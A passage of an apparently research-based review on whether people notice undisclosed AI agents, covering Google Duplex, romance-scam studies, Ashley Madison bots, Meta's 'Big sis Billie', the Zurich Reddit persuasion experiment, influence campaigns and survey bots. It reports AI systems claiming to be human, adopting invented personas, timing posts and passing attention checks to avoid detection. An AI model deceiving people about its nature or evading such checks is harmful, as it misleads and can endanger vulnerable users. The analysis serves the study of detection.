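An earlier example is Google Duplex, a system that phoned restaurants and salons to make bookings. It apparently passed as human in the calls Google presented at its 2018 launch, according to *The conversational action test* (Albert, Housley and colleagues, 2025). Its speech included pauses and "ums". Critics later questioned whether the calls were authentic, and Albert and colleagues found only five complete calls in public, which seemed to have been edited. A company chooses its best recordings for a launch, so these calls cannot show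 how often staff noticed they were talking to a machine.

Once Google released Duplex to the public, the system introduced itself as an automated booking service. Businesses then apparently began ignoring its calls as spam. This resembles the drop in sales after disclosure, but some businesses may have been avoiding unwanted calls in general. Human call-centre workers also placed up to 25% of the service's calls, so calculating a hit rate from businesses' reactions would require knowing which calls a machine had made.

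According to Albert and colleagues, an unannounced machine may pass on the phone because people who answer a call can reasonably assume that the caller is a person. This explanation is close to Levine's truth-default. A receptionist taking a booking needs a name, a date and a time, and has little reason to ask about anything else. The machine can therefore succeed even if it cannot handle the identity questions or small talk of a Turing test.

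Employees now also have to judge whether a customer's call comes from a machine. A first-person news report in the AI Incident Database describes an AI agent that phoned a company on a customer's behalf, complained that new customers got better deals and threatened to cancel. The reporter found that call-centre workers were struggling to tell whether callers were human. These workers speak to far more strangers than most people do, but practice improves their judgement only if they find out which callers were machines. They can also mistake real customers for machines, and the ADM+S Centre warns that people whose speech differs from what others expect may be more likely to have their humanity questioned.

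## Dating and romance scams

A romance scam can run for months, whereas a sales call lasts minutes, and the victim has to believe in the other person throughout. If a machine writes the messages, the victim has many chances to notice. Gressel and colleagues studied a type called romance baiting. The scammer makes contact through a dating profile or a text that seems to have reached a wrong number, spends weeks or months building trust, and then steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment.

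### A week with an undisclosed AI agent

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could do the trust-building. They recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks for what they called a study of online relationships. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, without knowing that one was an AI agent. The conversations were platonic, and the rules forbade calls, voice notes and pictures, so volunteers could not make the checks that a suspicious dater might try.

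Both partners followed a plan drawn from scammers' playbooks and victims' chats. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app. Participants then rated their trust in each partner before they learned about the AI.

The 22 people who finished the study trusted the agent more than the human overall (p = 0.007). The evidence was strongest for emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner (p = 0.004), and weaker for reliability (p = 0.076). Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the agent.

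They also complied more often with the agent's request to install an app than with the human's (46% against 18%, or about 10 people against 4). This result is less certain than the one for trust. Because the same people received both requests, the test depends on how many installed only one of the apps. The difference is statistically significant only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the agent's (p = 0.03). If one did not, p rises to 0.07. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but do not report how many people installed both apps. The two partners also recommended different apps under different pretexts.

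The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their jobs. Real scammers have months of practice and often work under threat of violence, so they might have earned more trust than the staff did. The study therefore doesn't show that an AI agent would outdo a real scammer.

High trust does not prove that participants thought the agent was a person, since people also confide in programs they know are programs. Participants' statements about their doubts are better evidence.

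### Doubts during the week

Some participants briefly wondered whether the agent was human, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided that it was. The participant who asked a partner about using AI did so because the answers were so "nice and caring", and was satisfied when the partner said he was typing between work projects. The agent's mistakes did not expose it either. It sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time, but participants accepted a simple apology for being forgetful.

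These doubts were nearly unprompted. Nobody had told participants that a partner might be a machine, although a questionnaire before the study had asked which AI assistants they used. Gressel and colleagues do not report how many participants had doubts, and at least one described them only after learning the truth, so hindsight could have magnified them. The saved chats could show how many people questioned the agent at the time. The study also gives no count of participants who doubted the human partner, so it has no false-alarm rate.

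Participants had good reason to drop their doubts. Both partners had introduced themselves as members of the study team, an endorsement that a stranger on a dating app doesn't have. People also forget names, so forgetting one is weak evidence that a partner is a machine.

In real scams, scammers can also talk victims out of their doubts, though the doubts may be about the money rather than the person. One victim told the researchers that they had called an investment risky. The scammer praised this caution and apologised for any discomfort, and the victim eventually invested.

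The participants who noticed the most signs of a machine may have left the study early. Of the 32 who enrolled, 10 withdrew, citing time or lack of interest. Someone who found one partner oddly mechanical might well lose interest, and nobody asked those who left what they thought of their partners.

Gressel and colleagues argue that their participants, most of whom had degrees, were probably more digitally literate than typical victims, who might therefore be even less likely to notice they were talking to a machine. But digital literacy may not help, since knowledge of LLMs did not help judges in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests. A real scam also lasts longer than a week, which gives the machine more time to make mistakes and the victim more time to become attached.

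### Choosing between two partners

After the trust ratings, the researchers disclosed that one partner had been an AI and asked which. Of the 22 participants, 20 chose correctly. A group of 22 people guessing at random would do that well about once in 16,500 attempts. Gressel and colleagues found this paradoxical, given how much the participants had trusted the agent. They attribute it to hindsight bias, which they think led participants to reinterpret oddities they had overlooked or excused.

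However, participants could not have known from hindsight alone which partner to pick. A simpler explanation is that choosing between two known partners is far easier than suspecting one of them without a warning.

Signal detection theory can give a rough estimate of how much easier it is to pick out a machine when asked than to notice one unprompted. By the formula for three-party tests, 91% correct choices correspond to a d′ of about 1.9. If people can tell machines from humans this well in an ordinary chat, but are so reluctant to accuse anybody that they would wrongly accuse only one human in 100, they would catch 33% of machines. If they would wrongly accuse only one human in 1,000, they would catch 11%. People who choose correctly nine times in ten when asked could therefore still miss about nine in ten machines when nobody asks, even if they remember their chats accurately. These figures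 are only illustrative because there were just 22 participants, and the 95% interval for the 91% runs from 71% to 99%.

The announcement described the AI as "designed to build trust", which may also have helped participants identify it. Participants who had found one partner unusually warm could have picked that partner even if nothing had seemed mechanical. The researchers asked participants to explain their choices in writing but do not report the explanations, which might show whether people relied on warmth or on mistakes. A neutrally worded announcement would have avoided the problem.

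### How scam compounds use LLMs

Gressel and colleagues also looked for evidence that scammers use AI in practice. Between 2022 and 2025, they interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 held other roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

The interviews covered LLMs from late 2024, and all 34 insiders from this period reported that their operations used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in messages to translate them or improve their tone, or pasted in the conversation so far to get a draft reply. One said, "It is all ChatGPT now, I do not speak a single word English."

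Some operations used bots to send the first greetings, and people took over when a target replied. The researchers received no reports of an operation that had fully automated the trust-building stage. According to insiders, trafficked workers still cost less than access to LLMs. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on making contact and building trust, so the incentive to automate could grow quickly as LLM prices fall.

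The interviews are good evidence that scammers use LLMs, but they cannot show what share of scam messages an LLM writes. The researchers found insiders through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so the sample may not represent the industry. The interviews also ended in 2025, and scammers may have automated more since then.

Insiders also described brief video calls in which software replaced the worker's face with the invented persona's. A victim who asks for such a call can correctly conclude that the partner is human and still be deceived about who the partner is.

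Automated filters are unlikely to warn the victim. Gressel and colleagues ran three moderation tools on 250 simulated week-long conversations from the first two stages of a scam. The tools flagged a few of them, but always because of an innocent message. One tool, for example, classed a joke about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. The tools check for abuse or explicit signs of crime, but scammers at these stages mostly send kind messages.

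### When a person sends messages that an AI wrote

A scam worker who pastes in replies from ChatGPT can truthfully deny being a bot. Asking whether a partner is a person or a machine leaves out the several ways the two can share the work.

| Arrangement | Who decides what to say | Who writes the words |
|---|---|---|
| An LLM translates or polishes a person's message | Person | Person and LLM |
| An LLM drafts replies and a person pastes them in | Mostly the LLM | LLM |
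| A bot sends the greeting and a person takes over | Bot, then person | Bot, then person |
| An AI agent runs the whole conversation | LLM | LLM |

The participant who asked a partner about using AI to reply was asking about the second arrangement, but was actually in the fourth. An honest "yes" from a human partner would have confirmed that an AI wrote the words, but not that the friend did not exist.

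Detection is also hard to score when people send messages that an AI drafted, because hit rates and false-alarm rates require each partner to be classed as either a human or a machine. Suppose someone has 100 matches on a dating app. AI agents run 10 of the accounts, 30 belong to people who paste in AI drafts, and 60 belong to people who write their own messages. The person accuses 8 of the agents, 15 of the people who use AI drafts and 6 of the others of being machines. The share of correct accusations is 28% if people who use AI drafts count as human and 79% if they count as machines.

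Researchers can avoid an arbitrary choice by reporting the three groups separately. They can also ask users separately whether a person was reading their messages, whether that person wrote the replies, and, most important for a fraud victim, whether the person was who they claimed to be.

Ordinary daters use LLMs in similar ways. In *Stuck in the Turing Matrix*, Collins (2026) gathered 2,716 posts and comments about AI from Reddit's dating forum, written between October 2017 and March 2025, and grouped them by which words appeared together. The themes included men using AI to write their texts to women and people using AI to write or edit their profiles. Posters debated whether this was ethical. They also discussed what happens when two people meet and one is unlike the messages an AI wrote for them. Meeting in person would expose a bot, but in these cases the match is a real person who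 did not write their own messages.

Other posts were about bot profiles with no person behind them, and complaints about AI-generated profiles predate ChatGPT. The posts cannot show how often daters discover that an AI wrote a match's messages, because those who never find out don't post about it.

Real daters also get mistaken for bots, like the Reddit user in RealityTest whose match stopped replying. Polished AI drafts probably make this mistake more common, because a real person's messages then show the same signs as an AI agent's. Collins also found a theme of users banned by a dating app's algorithm. Some may have been real people whom the software mistook for bots, although the themes do not include the reasons for the bans.

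### The Ashley Madison bots

Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, used bots that posed as women long before LLMs were common. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, sued the site's operators in December 2016. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), the site had 28,417 fake profiles in 2014, all but three of them female. The fake profiles sent automated replies and stock messages to members with no credits in their accounts.

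The operators agreed to pay $1.6 million to settle the federal and state cases (FTC, 2016), so no court ruled on the allegations. But an Ernst & Young report commissioned by the company supports the central allegation. According to the report, cited by Reuters (2016), the company shut down its fake profiles in the United States, Canada and Australia in 2014 and elsewhere by late 2015. Another company, JDI Dating, paid $616,165 in 2014 to settle an FTC case over similar practices.

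In August 2015, hackers published Ashley Madison's source code and a small part of its member data. Gizmodo's *Ashley Madison Code Shows More Women, and More Bots* identified 70,572 bot accounts in the data. This count may be higher than the FTC's because the data covered more than one year. Bots had sent mail to about 20 million of the 31 million men in the database and opened chats with about 11 million. The opening lines in the code were as simple as "how r u?" and "anybody home? lol".

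This case avoids two common problems with exposed deployments, because a hack revealed it whether or not users were suspicious, and the leaked data show how many men the bots contacted. The leak still can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because its activity records cover only what the bots did. Gizmodo found signs in the code that the company also stored members' messages, which could have shown how many men questioned a bot, but the hackers did not release them.

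Purchases are a poor measure of whether people can detect a bot. According to leaked company emails reported in *How Ashley Madison conned users into paying to flirt with fembots* (Reed, 2015), 80% of first purchases came from men trying to contact a bot or read a message from one. Men had to buy credits before they could reply, so they paid before they could question the bot. The figure shows that a photograph and a greeting could persuade men to pay, but not whether the bots could have kept up a conversation.

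Researchers also cannot assume that the men who did not pay had recognised the bots, because they may instead have disliked the price or lost interest. By the FTC's figures, a little over 1.4 million Americans paid for the site's services between 2002 and 2015, while American men created 15.8 million profiles. That is about one paying customer for every 11 male profiles.

Some users discovered that the women messaging them were bots. Fortune (2016) mentions one customer who demanded a refund for this reason. Reed describes another user's formal complaint and a letter in which California's attorney general asked the company to explain itself. The company blamed "criminal elements" for the fake profiles.

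Complaints surely understate how many people noticed they were talking to bots. Fortune reported that the company told customers who disputed charges that it would mail records of their activity to their homes. This gave married men who had recognised a bot a strong reason not to complain.

Lawsuits may overstate how often users are deceived. Courthouse News reports that one user, Poyet, stated in a class action that he would never have joined had he known that most of the female profiles contacting him were fake. He may well have been deceived, but a plaintiff who admitted to recognising the bots would undermine his own case. The FTC similarly alleged that consumers had "no way" to tell which profiles were fake. It based this on the profiles containing the same kind of information as real ones, and did not test whether users could tell.

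### A labelled chatbot taken for a real woman

Ashley Madison concealed its bots, but users can also mistake a chatbot for a person when it is labelled as a machine. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters report, describes the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who exchanged romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona. In March 2025 he set out to meet her in New York, fell on his way to the train, and died three days later.

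The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the chatbot's name. A notice at the top of the chat also stated that AI generated the messages, but the bot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. A blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic, appeared next to the profile picture. When Wongbandue repeatedly asked whether Billie was "real", the bot replied that it was and later gave him an address. He may have been asking whether the invitation was sincere as well as whether Billie was human, and the bot's answer was false in both senses.

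His family told Horwitz that he had never fully regained his mental focus after a stroke, had recently become confused, and was waiting for a dementia screening. His case doesn't show how often other users misunderstand such labels. But healthy people miss disclosures too, as many did in van der Goot and colleagues' pizza experiment.

Wongbandue's family read the same chat after his fall. His daughter recognised the chatbot at once and said, "Mom, it's an AI." His wife replied, "It's a what?" People who do not already know what "AI" stands for learn little from seeing it as a label.

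Wongbandue's daughter believes he would probably have been deterred if the bot had not claimed to be real. An experiment could test this by showing people the same labelled chatbot with and without such a claim, then asking whom they thought they were talking to. Meta's internal guidelines did not bar bots from telling users they were real people. Four months after Wongbandue's death, a Reuters reporter who chatted with Big sis Billie and other Meta personas received the same assurance.

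## Political debate and messages to officials

Unlike a dating app message, which goes to one person, a comment in a political forum may reach thousands of readers who never reply. Their silence could mean that they thought the commenter was a person, or that they recognised a machine and kept reading. The best-documented covert deployment in such a forum is an experiment that a University of Zurich team ran on Reddit from November 2024 to March 2025. The team set out to measure persuasion, but the experiment also produced some evidence about detection.

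### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. Any comment that answers the opening post directly must challenge some part of the opinion. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". The forum bans bots and undisclosed AI-generated comments.

The researchers have not made their names public. According to their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their system skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to one of three conditions. The table shows what the LLM was given in each condition and how often its comments earned a delta.

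| Condition | What the LLM had to work with | Comments that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalization | The post and a guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community aligned | The post and extra training on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comments, for comparison | – | 3% | 2–3% |

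A separate LLM made the guesses about posters from their last 100 posts and comments. For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and another LLM chose among them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content before it was posted. The system added a random delay, centred on 15 minutes and at least 10, so that unusually fast replies would not reveal that the accounts were automated. The accounts count as AI agents because the researchers approved the comments but wrote none of them.

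The deployment was undisclosed, and many comments actively concealed it by claiming a human life story. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes accounts that wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape and as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* also lists a surrogate mother, doctors, lawyers and veterans among the personas.

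The team told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. Moderators, Reddit and outside researchers condemned the study as unethical, and the team gave up its plan to publish. The researchers revealed the experiment themselves, so its inclusion in the record did not depend on a user detecting a machine.

### How many comments and accounts

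Published totals for the experiment's comments differ. The Decoder gives 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed a public archive of 1,532 comments, 251 fewer, most likely because the missing ones had been deleted. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a condensed copy of 404 Media's report, says hundreds of the comments disappeared from Reddit overnight after the news broke. The draft paper covers only 1,061 posts, probably because the team wrote it while the experiment was still running.

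Sources also differ on the number of accounts. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the researchers tried to launch 34 accounts. Within two weeks, Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them, so they could still post but nobody else could see their comments. The other 13 kept operating. The archive contains comments from 33 accounts, and Jaidka and Ahmed mention both 33 and 34 without explaining the difference. The missing account may never have posted, or all its comments may have been deleted before Reddit allowed the archive's release.

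If the archive includes all 13 surviving accounts, it also includes 20 of the banned ones. The forum's members may therefore have been unable to see some of the archived comments. An estimate of how often members noticed they were reading a machine's comments would have to exclude any they could not see.

Members also saw few comments from any one account. The researchers reported that the 13 surviving accounts posted 10 to 15 comments a day. This must be their combined output, since 1,783 comments over four months is about 15 a day, so each account posted roughly once a day. The researchers estimated that the whole forum produced about 7,000 comments a day, so their agents wrote around 0.2% of them. Logan MacGregor, a moderator, speaks of tens of thousands a day, which would make the share even smaller. Other operators' bots may also have been active, so the forum's base rate of bot comments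 is unknown.

### What a delta measures

A delta shows that the poster found a comment persuasive, or at least said so, but not that the poster believed a person had written it. People will argue with a machine that they know to be one. In *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025), a YouTube account's profile described it as an AI agent that checked facts and started debates, yet some of its comments received likes, and some users replied to agree or argue.

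The three conditions also give little support to the idea that posters withheld deltas from comments that seemed machine-made. The community-aligned model was trained on comments by successful members, so it should have sounded most like the forum, but it earned deltas about half as often as the other two. The extra training may have made its arguments weaker. If so, the quality of the arguments mattered more to posters than a familiar style.

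The delta rates are probably too high. The team discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts (55%) because they were later deleted. Posters who delete a discussion are perhaps less likely to have awarded a delta, so excluding these posts would raise the rate. It is unclear from the draft whether the human comparison also excludes them. Dividing all 137 deltas by all 1,783 comments gives 7.7%, which is lower than the rate in any of the three conditions but still almost three times the human figure. The 1,783 comments may, however, include some that nobody could see.

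Alpert and Adams (2025) point out in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* that the researchers did not check whether the posters they debated were human. If some posters were using AI, neither their deltas nor their failure to notice a machine is evidence about human beings.

### Whether members noticed

The draft paper's only direct evidence on detection is a remark near the end that members "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". The researchers take this as confirmation that people have trouble telling AI-generated text from human writing.

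If the remark is accurate for all 1,061 posts, open accusations were very rare. If the posts are also independent, the 95% interval for the true rate of accusations runs up to about 0.3%. This limit covers only public accusations, and there are good reasons to think more members noticed than spoke up.

One reason is that the forum's Rule 3 tells members not to accuse one another of arguing in bad faith. The moderators' announcement, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), opens by clarifying that Rule 3 would not prevent members from discussing the fake AI accounts named in the post. The moderators probably added this because the rule normally bars members from calling each other bots. A suspicious member who followed the rules would have reported the account privately, in a queue that the researchers could not see.

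The invented identities made it riskier to accuse a commenter of being a machine, because a self-described rape survivor might be a real one. Daters face a milder version of this problem when they decide whether to test if a match is human.

At least one member did notice a bot. MacGregor was an ordinary user for part of the experiment, and in Community Signal's *University of Zurich Researchers Conducted an AI Persuasion Experiment* he recalls taking an interest in an account that kept appearing in the same discussions as he did. He first suspected a foreign government's disinformation campaign, but the comments didn't fit that explanation. He says he "clearly identified" the account as a bot and regrets not reporting it.

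Hindsight bias may have affected MacGregor's memory, because he gave the interview after learning what the account was. But he recalls a specific and partly mistaken theory, which is less typical of hindsight than a general feeling of having known. His case is also compatible with the researchers' remark, because he noticed but kept quiet, so the thread has no record of it.

It is unclear how many others did the same. MacGregor could not estimate how many people had read the comments, so the hit rate cannot be calculated. The false-alarm rate is also unknown, because nobody has published how often members suspected human accounts during the same months, and members may have accused humans just as rarely.

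Some of the missing evidence could still exist. The archive Jaidka and Ahmed used contains only the agents' own comments, so it cannot show whether anyone replied with an accusation. A researcher with the full threads could look for accusations, including those that moderators removed under Rule 3. The moderators could count the private reports against the 13 surviving accounts and compare them with reports against human accounts of similar age and activity. That comparison would give a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for unprompted reports, which no study of this forum has yet provided.

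MacGregor also says that once the moderators had the list of accounts, they could confirm that the comments were AI-generated. This is weak evidence that the comments were recognisable, because the moderators already knew which accounts used AI. A fairer test would have mixed the 13 AI accounts with 13 human ones.

General suspicion of a website does not necessarily help people identify particular machines. One reader who commented on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) estimated that about 95% of Reddit was bots. Another was sure that the members of a small group about an old video game were human, having got to know many of them well. Judging accounts by that estimate, the first reader would identify the bots but also mistake nearly every human for one. The second relied on long acquaintance, which members of a forum with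 millions of subscribers mostly lack.

### What Reddit's filters removed

Reddit caught far more of the accounts than its users are known to have caught, banning 21 of 34 (62%) within two weeks. A spokesperson says in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed the experiment. But Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, wrote that the company had not known about the experiment, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit had evidently recognised the accounts as inauthentic without knowing who ran them or why.

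The 62% does not measure how well Reddit's filters recognise AI-generated text, because a platform can detect suspicious accounts from signs unrelated to their writing, such as a new account posting immediately or several accounts sharing a connection. Reddit has not published which signs its filters used, but the timing suggests that the accounts' behaviour mattered more than their prose. The filters caught 21 accounts in the first fortnight, while the other 13 were still active when the experiment ended, after months of posting comments from what was apparently the same system. If the writing had triggered the bans, those 13 should have been banned later too.

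Filters can also remove comments that are openly labelled as machine-written. YouTube took down many of the first comments by the labelled bot account in *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender*. The bot's creators suspected that the cause was either the links in the comments or the disclosure that a bot had written them. If it was the disclosure, operators who wanted to keep posting would have had a reason to hide that they were using a bot.

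Alpert and Adams ask whether 13 accounts survived because of a technical failure or a decision not to act. It is also hard to tell whether catching the other 21 was an achievement, because nobody outside Reddit knows how many real newcomers its filters banned in the same two weeks. A filter that hides most new accounts would catch most new bots, but it would have a very high false-alarm rate.

The filters also changed which accounts members had to judge. The accounts still visible had passed an automated check and may have looked more like ordinary users than the banned ones did. Members might have recognised some of the 21 banned accounts if they had seen more of them. The lack of public accusations is therefore evidence mainly about machines that can get past filters.

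### Clues in the archived comments

Jaidka and Ahmed's analysis of the archive helps to establish whether the comments gave members any clues that a machine wrote them, though the researchers did not study detection. They used an LLM to label the 1,532 comments and checked samples of the labels by hand. The agents mentioned an identity, their own or the other person's, in 67% of comments, and claimed one for themselves in 43%. They cited outside sources such as laws or research in 75% and personal experience in 65%. They disagreed with or corrected the other person in 93%.

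According to earlier studies of the same forum, most human counter-arguments contain no claim to authority, and those that do usually rely on personal experience. People also agree and disagree about equally often. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the differences were probably characteristic of the covert agents.

Part of this signature may come from how the comparison was made. Jaidka and Ahmed did not analyse human comments from the same threads, though they call doing so a priority for future work, and the earlier studies used other samples. The forum also requires that direct replies challenge the original post, so any account that mostly writes such replies will disagree often.

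Even if the signature is real, it would have been almost useless for judging a single comment. Suppose that 20% of human comments and 75% of the agents' comments cite an outside source, and that agents write 0.2% of all comments. Then only about 0.7% of the comments that cite a source would come from an agent.

A pattern is easier to see across an account's history than in a single comment. An agent that claims expertise, cites a source and corrects the poster nearly every time begins to look odd after 20 comments, because a person might cite research in one comment and tell a joke in the next. Invented personal details can also conflict. The account that wrote "as a Black man" was called genevievestrome, which proves nothing because users can choose any name, but it might have led a curious reader to look further. MacGregor became suspicious by seeing the same account in several discussions.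 Few readers would have come across the same account repeatedly, since each one posted only about once a day in a forum this size.

The text on Reddit may have contained enough information to identify the agents without members visibly using it, as in Yan and colleagues' group chats. The researchers could tell that chat participants had not used the information because they had to give an answer, but nobody asked the Reddit members.

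### Closed platforms where researchers did ask

Three earlier studies either put similar agents on closed copies of social media or showed people the agents' posts. They are mainly useful as a contrast with the Reddit experiment, because they were small or artificial and used LLMs from 2023 and 2024.

In *LLMs Among Us* (2024), Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner ran discussions on a private server that used Mastodon, free software for social networks. Ten personas, running on GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude, joined the human participants. The participants knew that both bots and humans were present but not how many of each. In surveys after each round, they correctly identified other users as bots or humans only 42% of the time. The choice of persona affected their answers much more than the choice of LLM, which fits the large effect of personas in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests.

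Accuracy below 50% can result from a reluctance to answer "bot" when most accounts are bots, rather than from systematically mistaking bots for humans and humans for bots. Suppose that 70% of the accounts on a server are bots, and that participants answer "bot" for 30% of the bots and 30% of the humans. They would correctly identify 21 bots and 21 humans in every 100 accounts, giving 42% accuracy with a d′ of zero. The observed 42% is therefore hard to interpret without separate rates for bots and humans.

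For a follow-up, *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024), Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues recruited over 1,000 people to read existing discussion threads and sort bot posts from human ones. These participants also knew they were looking for bots, but they could not interact with the accounts. They did poorly too, but reported some discomfort when reading LLM-generated posts, much as the participants in the group chats rated AI teammates as slightly less human.

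In *Sleeper Social Bots* (2024), Doshi, Novacic and colleagues at the University of Southern California had ChatGPT-based bots with distinct political views discuss a fictional ballot proposition with college students, again on a private Mastodon server. The students failed to identify the bots. Doshi and colleagues describe the work as a demonstration and its findings as preliminary. The students' failure to identify the bots is informative only if we also know how many humans they suspected of being bots.

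The two studies by Radivojevic and colleagues asked participants to judge who was a machine, so they probably overestimate how often members of a real forum would suspect one. The draft from Zurich relied on public accusations, which surely underestimate how often members were suspicious. The true rate of recognition on r/ChangeMyView could lie almost anywhere between the two.

### Comments and letters to officials

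Public officials regularly receive messages from strangers and are supposed to take them seriously, so they are an obvious target for machine-written text. They also leave records of how they responded. Two field studies used these records, both with language models much weaker than today's.

In October 2019, Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, had a bot write comments on Idaho's application to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019), Weiss reports that the bot submitted 1,001 comments to a federal website in four days. They made up 55% of the 1,810 comments the government received on the application. Weiss then told the agency about the bot's comments and withdrew them.

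The website's acceptance of the comments shows only that no automatic check stopped them, not that they fooled anyone. Officials might have become suspicious later, when they read the comments, or might never have asked who wrote them as long as the arguments were relevant. To measure human judgement, Weiss ran a separate survey of 108 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Even after practising on more obvious examples, they classified only 49.6% of the submitted bot comments correctly, about the rate expected by chance. These workers had some training and were explicitly asked to judge the comments, but they were not the officials who handle such comments.

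For *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to some 7,000 US state legislators in 2020. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an LLM that preceded ChatGPT, wrote the rest. Legislators replied to 17.3% of the human-written emails and 15.4% of the machine-written ones, a small but statistically significant difference.

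Nobody asked the legislators about machines, so the experiment could not create suspicion. The formula for estimating detection from purchases also applies to replies. If legislators never answer emails they recognise as machine-written, and answer all others at the same rate, they recognised (17.3 − 15.4) / 17.3, or about 11%, of the machine-written emails. If they answer the emails they recognise at half the usual rate, the estimate doubles to 22%.

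False alarms change the estimate further. If legislators also mistook 20% of the human-written emails for machine-written ones and ignored them, the same reply rates would mean that they had recognised about 29% of the machine-written emails, rather than 11%.

The gap in reply rates may also have nothing to do with detection. GPT-3 may have written duller or less coherent emails, and a busy office may skip a confusing message without wondering whether a person wrote it. Conversely, many offices reply as a matter of policy or leave the answer to a junior member of staff. An office that answers every voter in its district would reply at the same rate even if its staff recognised every machine-written email. Reply rates therefore cannot show what officials believed about who wrote to them, but they do show how officials treat the two kinds of message. That matters because a machine that gets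 as many replies as people do takes up as much of an official's time.

An advocacy group that sends a single AI-written letter can't tell from either a reply or silence whether the legislator's office noticed. Legislators left even human-written emails unanswered about 83% of the time. Kreps and Kriner could compare responses to AI-written and human-written emails only because they had sent thousands of each.

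### Influence campaigns that AI companies exposed

Outside research, AI companies have revealed some cases in which operators used their models to run undisclosed agents for political purposes. By 2024, OpenAI had reported stopping several covert influence campaigns. Jaidka and Ahmed note that such reports describe attempts to generate comments and fake personas, and that some of these attempts failed to gain much of an audience.

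Anthropic described a more automated case in *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (2025). A commercial operator had used Anthropic's model, Claude, to run more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X. Claude wrote comments and decided when each persona should comment, like or share a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, though none of their content went viral.

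The operator had instructed the personas to respond with humour and sarcasm if anyone accused them of being bots. It evidently expected accusations, but the instruction does not show how many the personas received. Sarcasm could work well in a political argument, where people often call their opponents bots as an insult and human opponents often laugh it off.

AI companies can find campaigns in their own records even if no reader noticed them, so these cases avoid some of the selection bias that affects bots exposed by users. But a company can find only campaigns that use its service, and an operator who runs an open-weight model on private hardware leaves it no records to search. The reported campaigns are therefore not a representative sample, and the reports lack the figures needed to calculate a detection rate.

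## Research studies, classrooms and online games

Survey researchers know how many responses they received, and universities know how many exam answers their staff marked, whereas nobody knows how many Reddit users read the Zurich team's comments. Researchers and teachers also have a professional reason to check that answers came from the right person, so if they miss machines, a lack of warning isn't the cause.

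### AI agents that answer surveys

Online surveys have long relied on the assumption that a coherent answer comes from a person. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested this assumption with an AI agent that completed surveys on its own. The agent answered as an invented person with a set age, income, education and political party, and kept track of its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent.

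Survey designers use attention checks, questions that a careful reader gets right and a careless person or simple bot often gets wrong. Westwood's agent took 20 of these checks 300 times each and failed 10 of the 6,000 trials. Other checks use tasks that an LLM can do easily and most people can't, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. The agent got past these checks by declining 97.7% of the tasks. When instructed to type 17 if human and the first digits of pi if an LLM, it typed 17 every time.

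It was less convincing on general knowledge, because it named 74.8% of state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person. But a researcher who excluded everyone with a high score would also exclude real people who know the capitals.

Westwood also calculated that adding between 10 and 52 fake, biased responses would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) puts the cost at five cents a response.

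These results show what an agent can do when somebody gives it a survey. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing a survey this way is much easier than keeping an account on a recruitment platform, taking part repeatedly, and passing checks that compare behaviour across many surveys. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody can repeat the tests. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the matter, but the objection is sound. A 99.8% pass rate does not measure how many agents are answering surveys now.

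### How many respondents are machines

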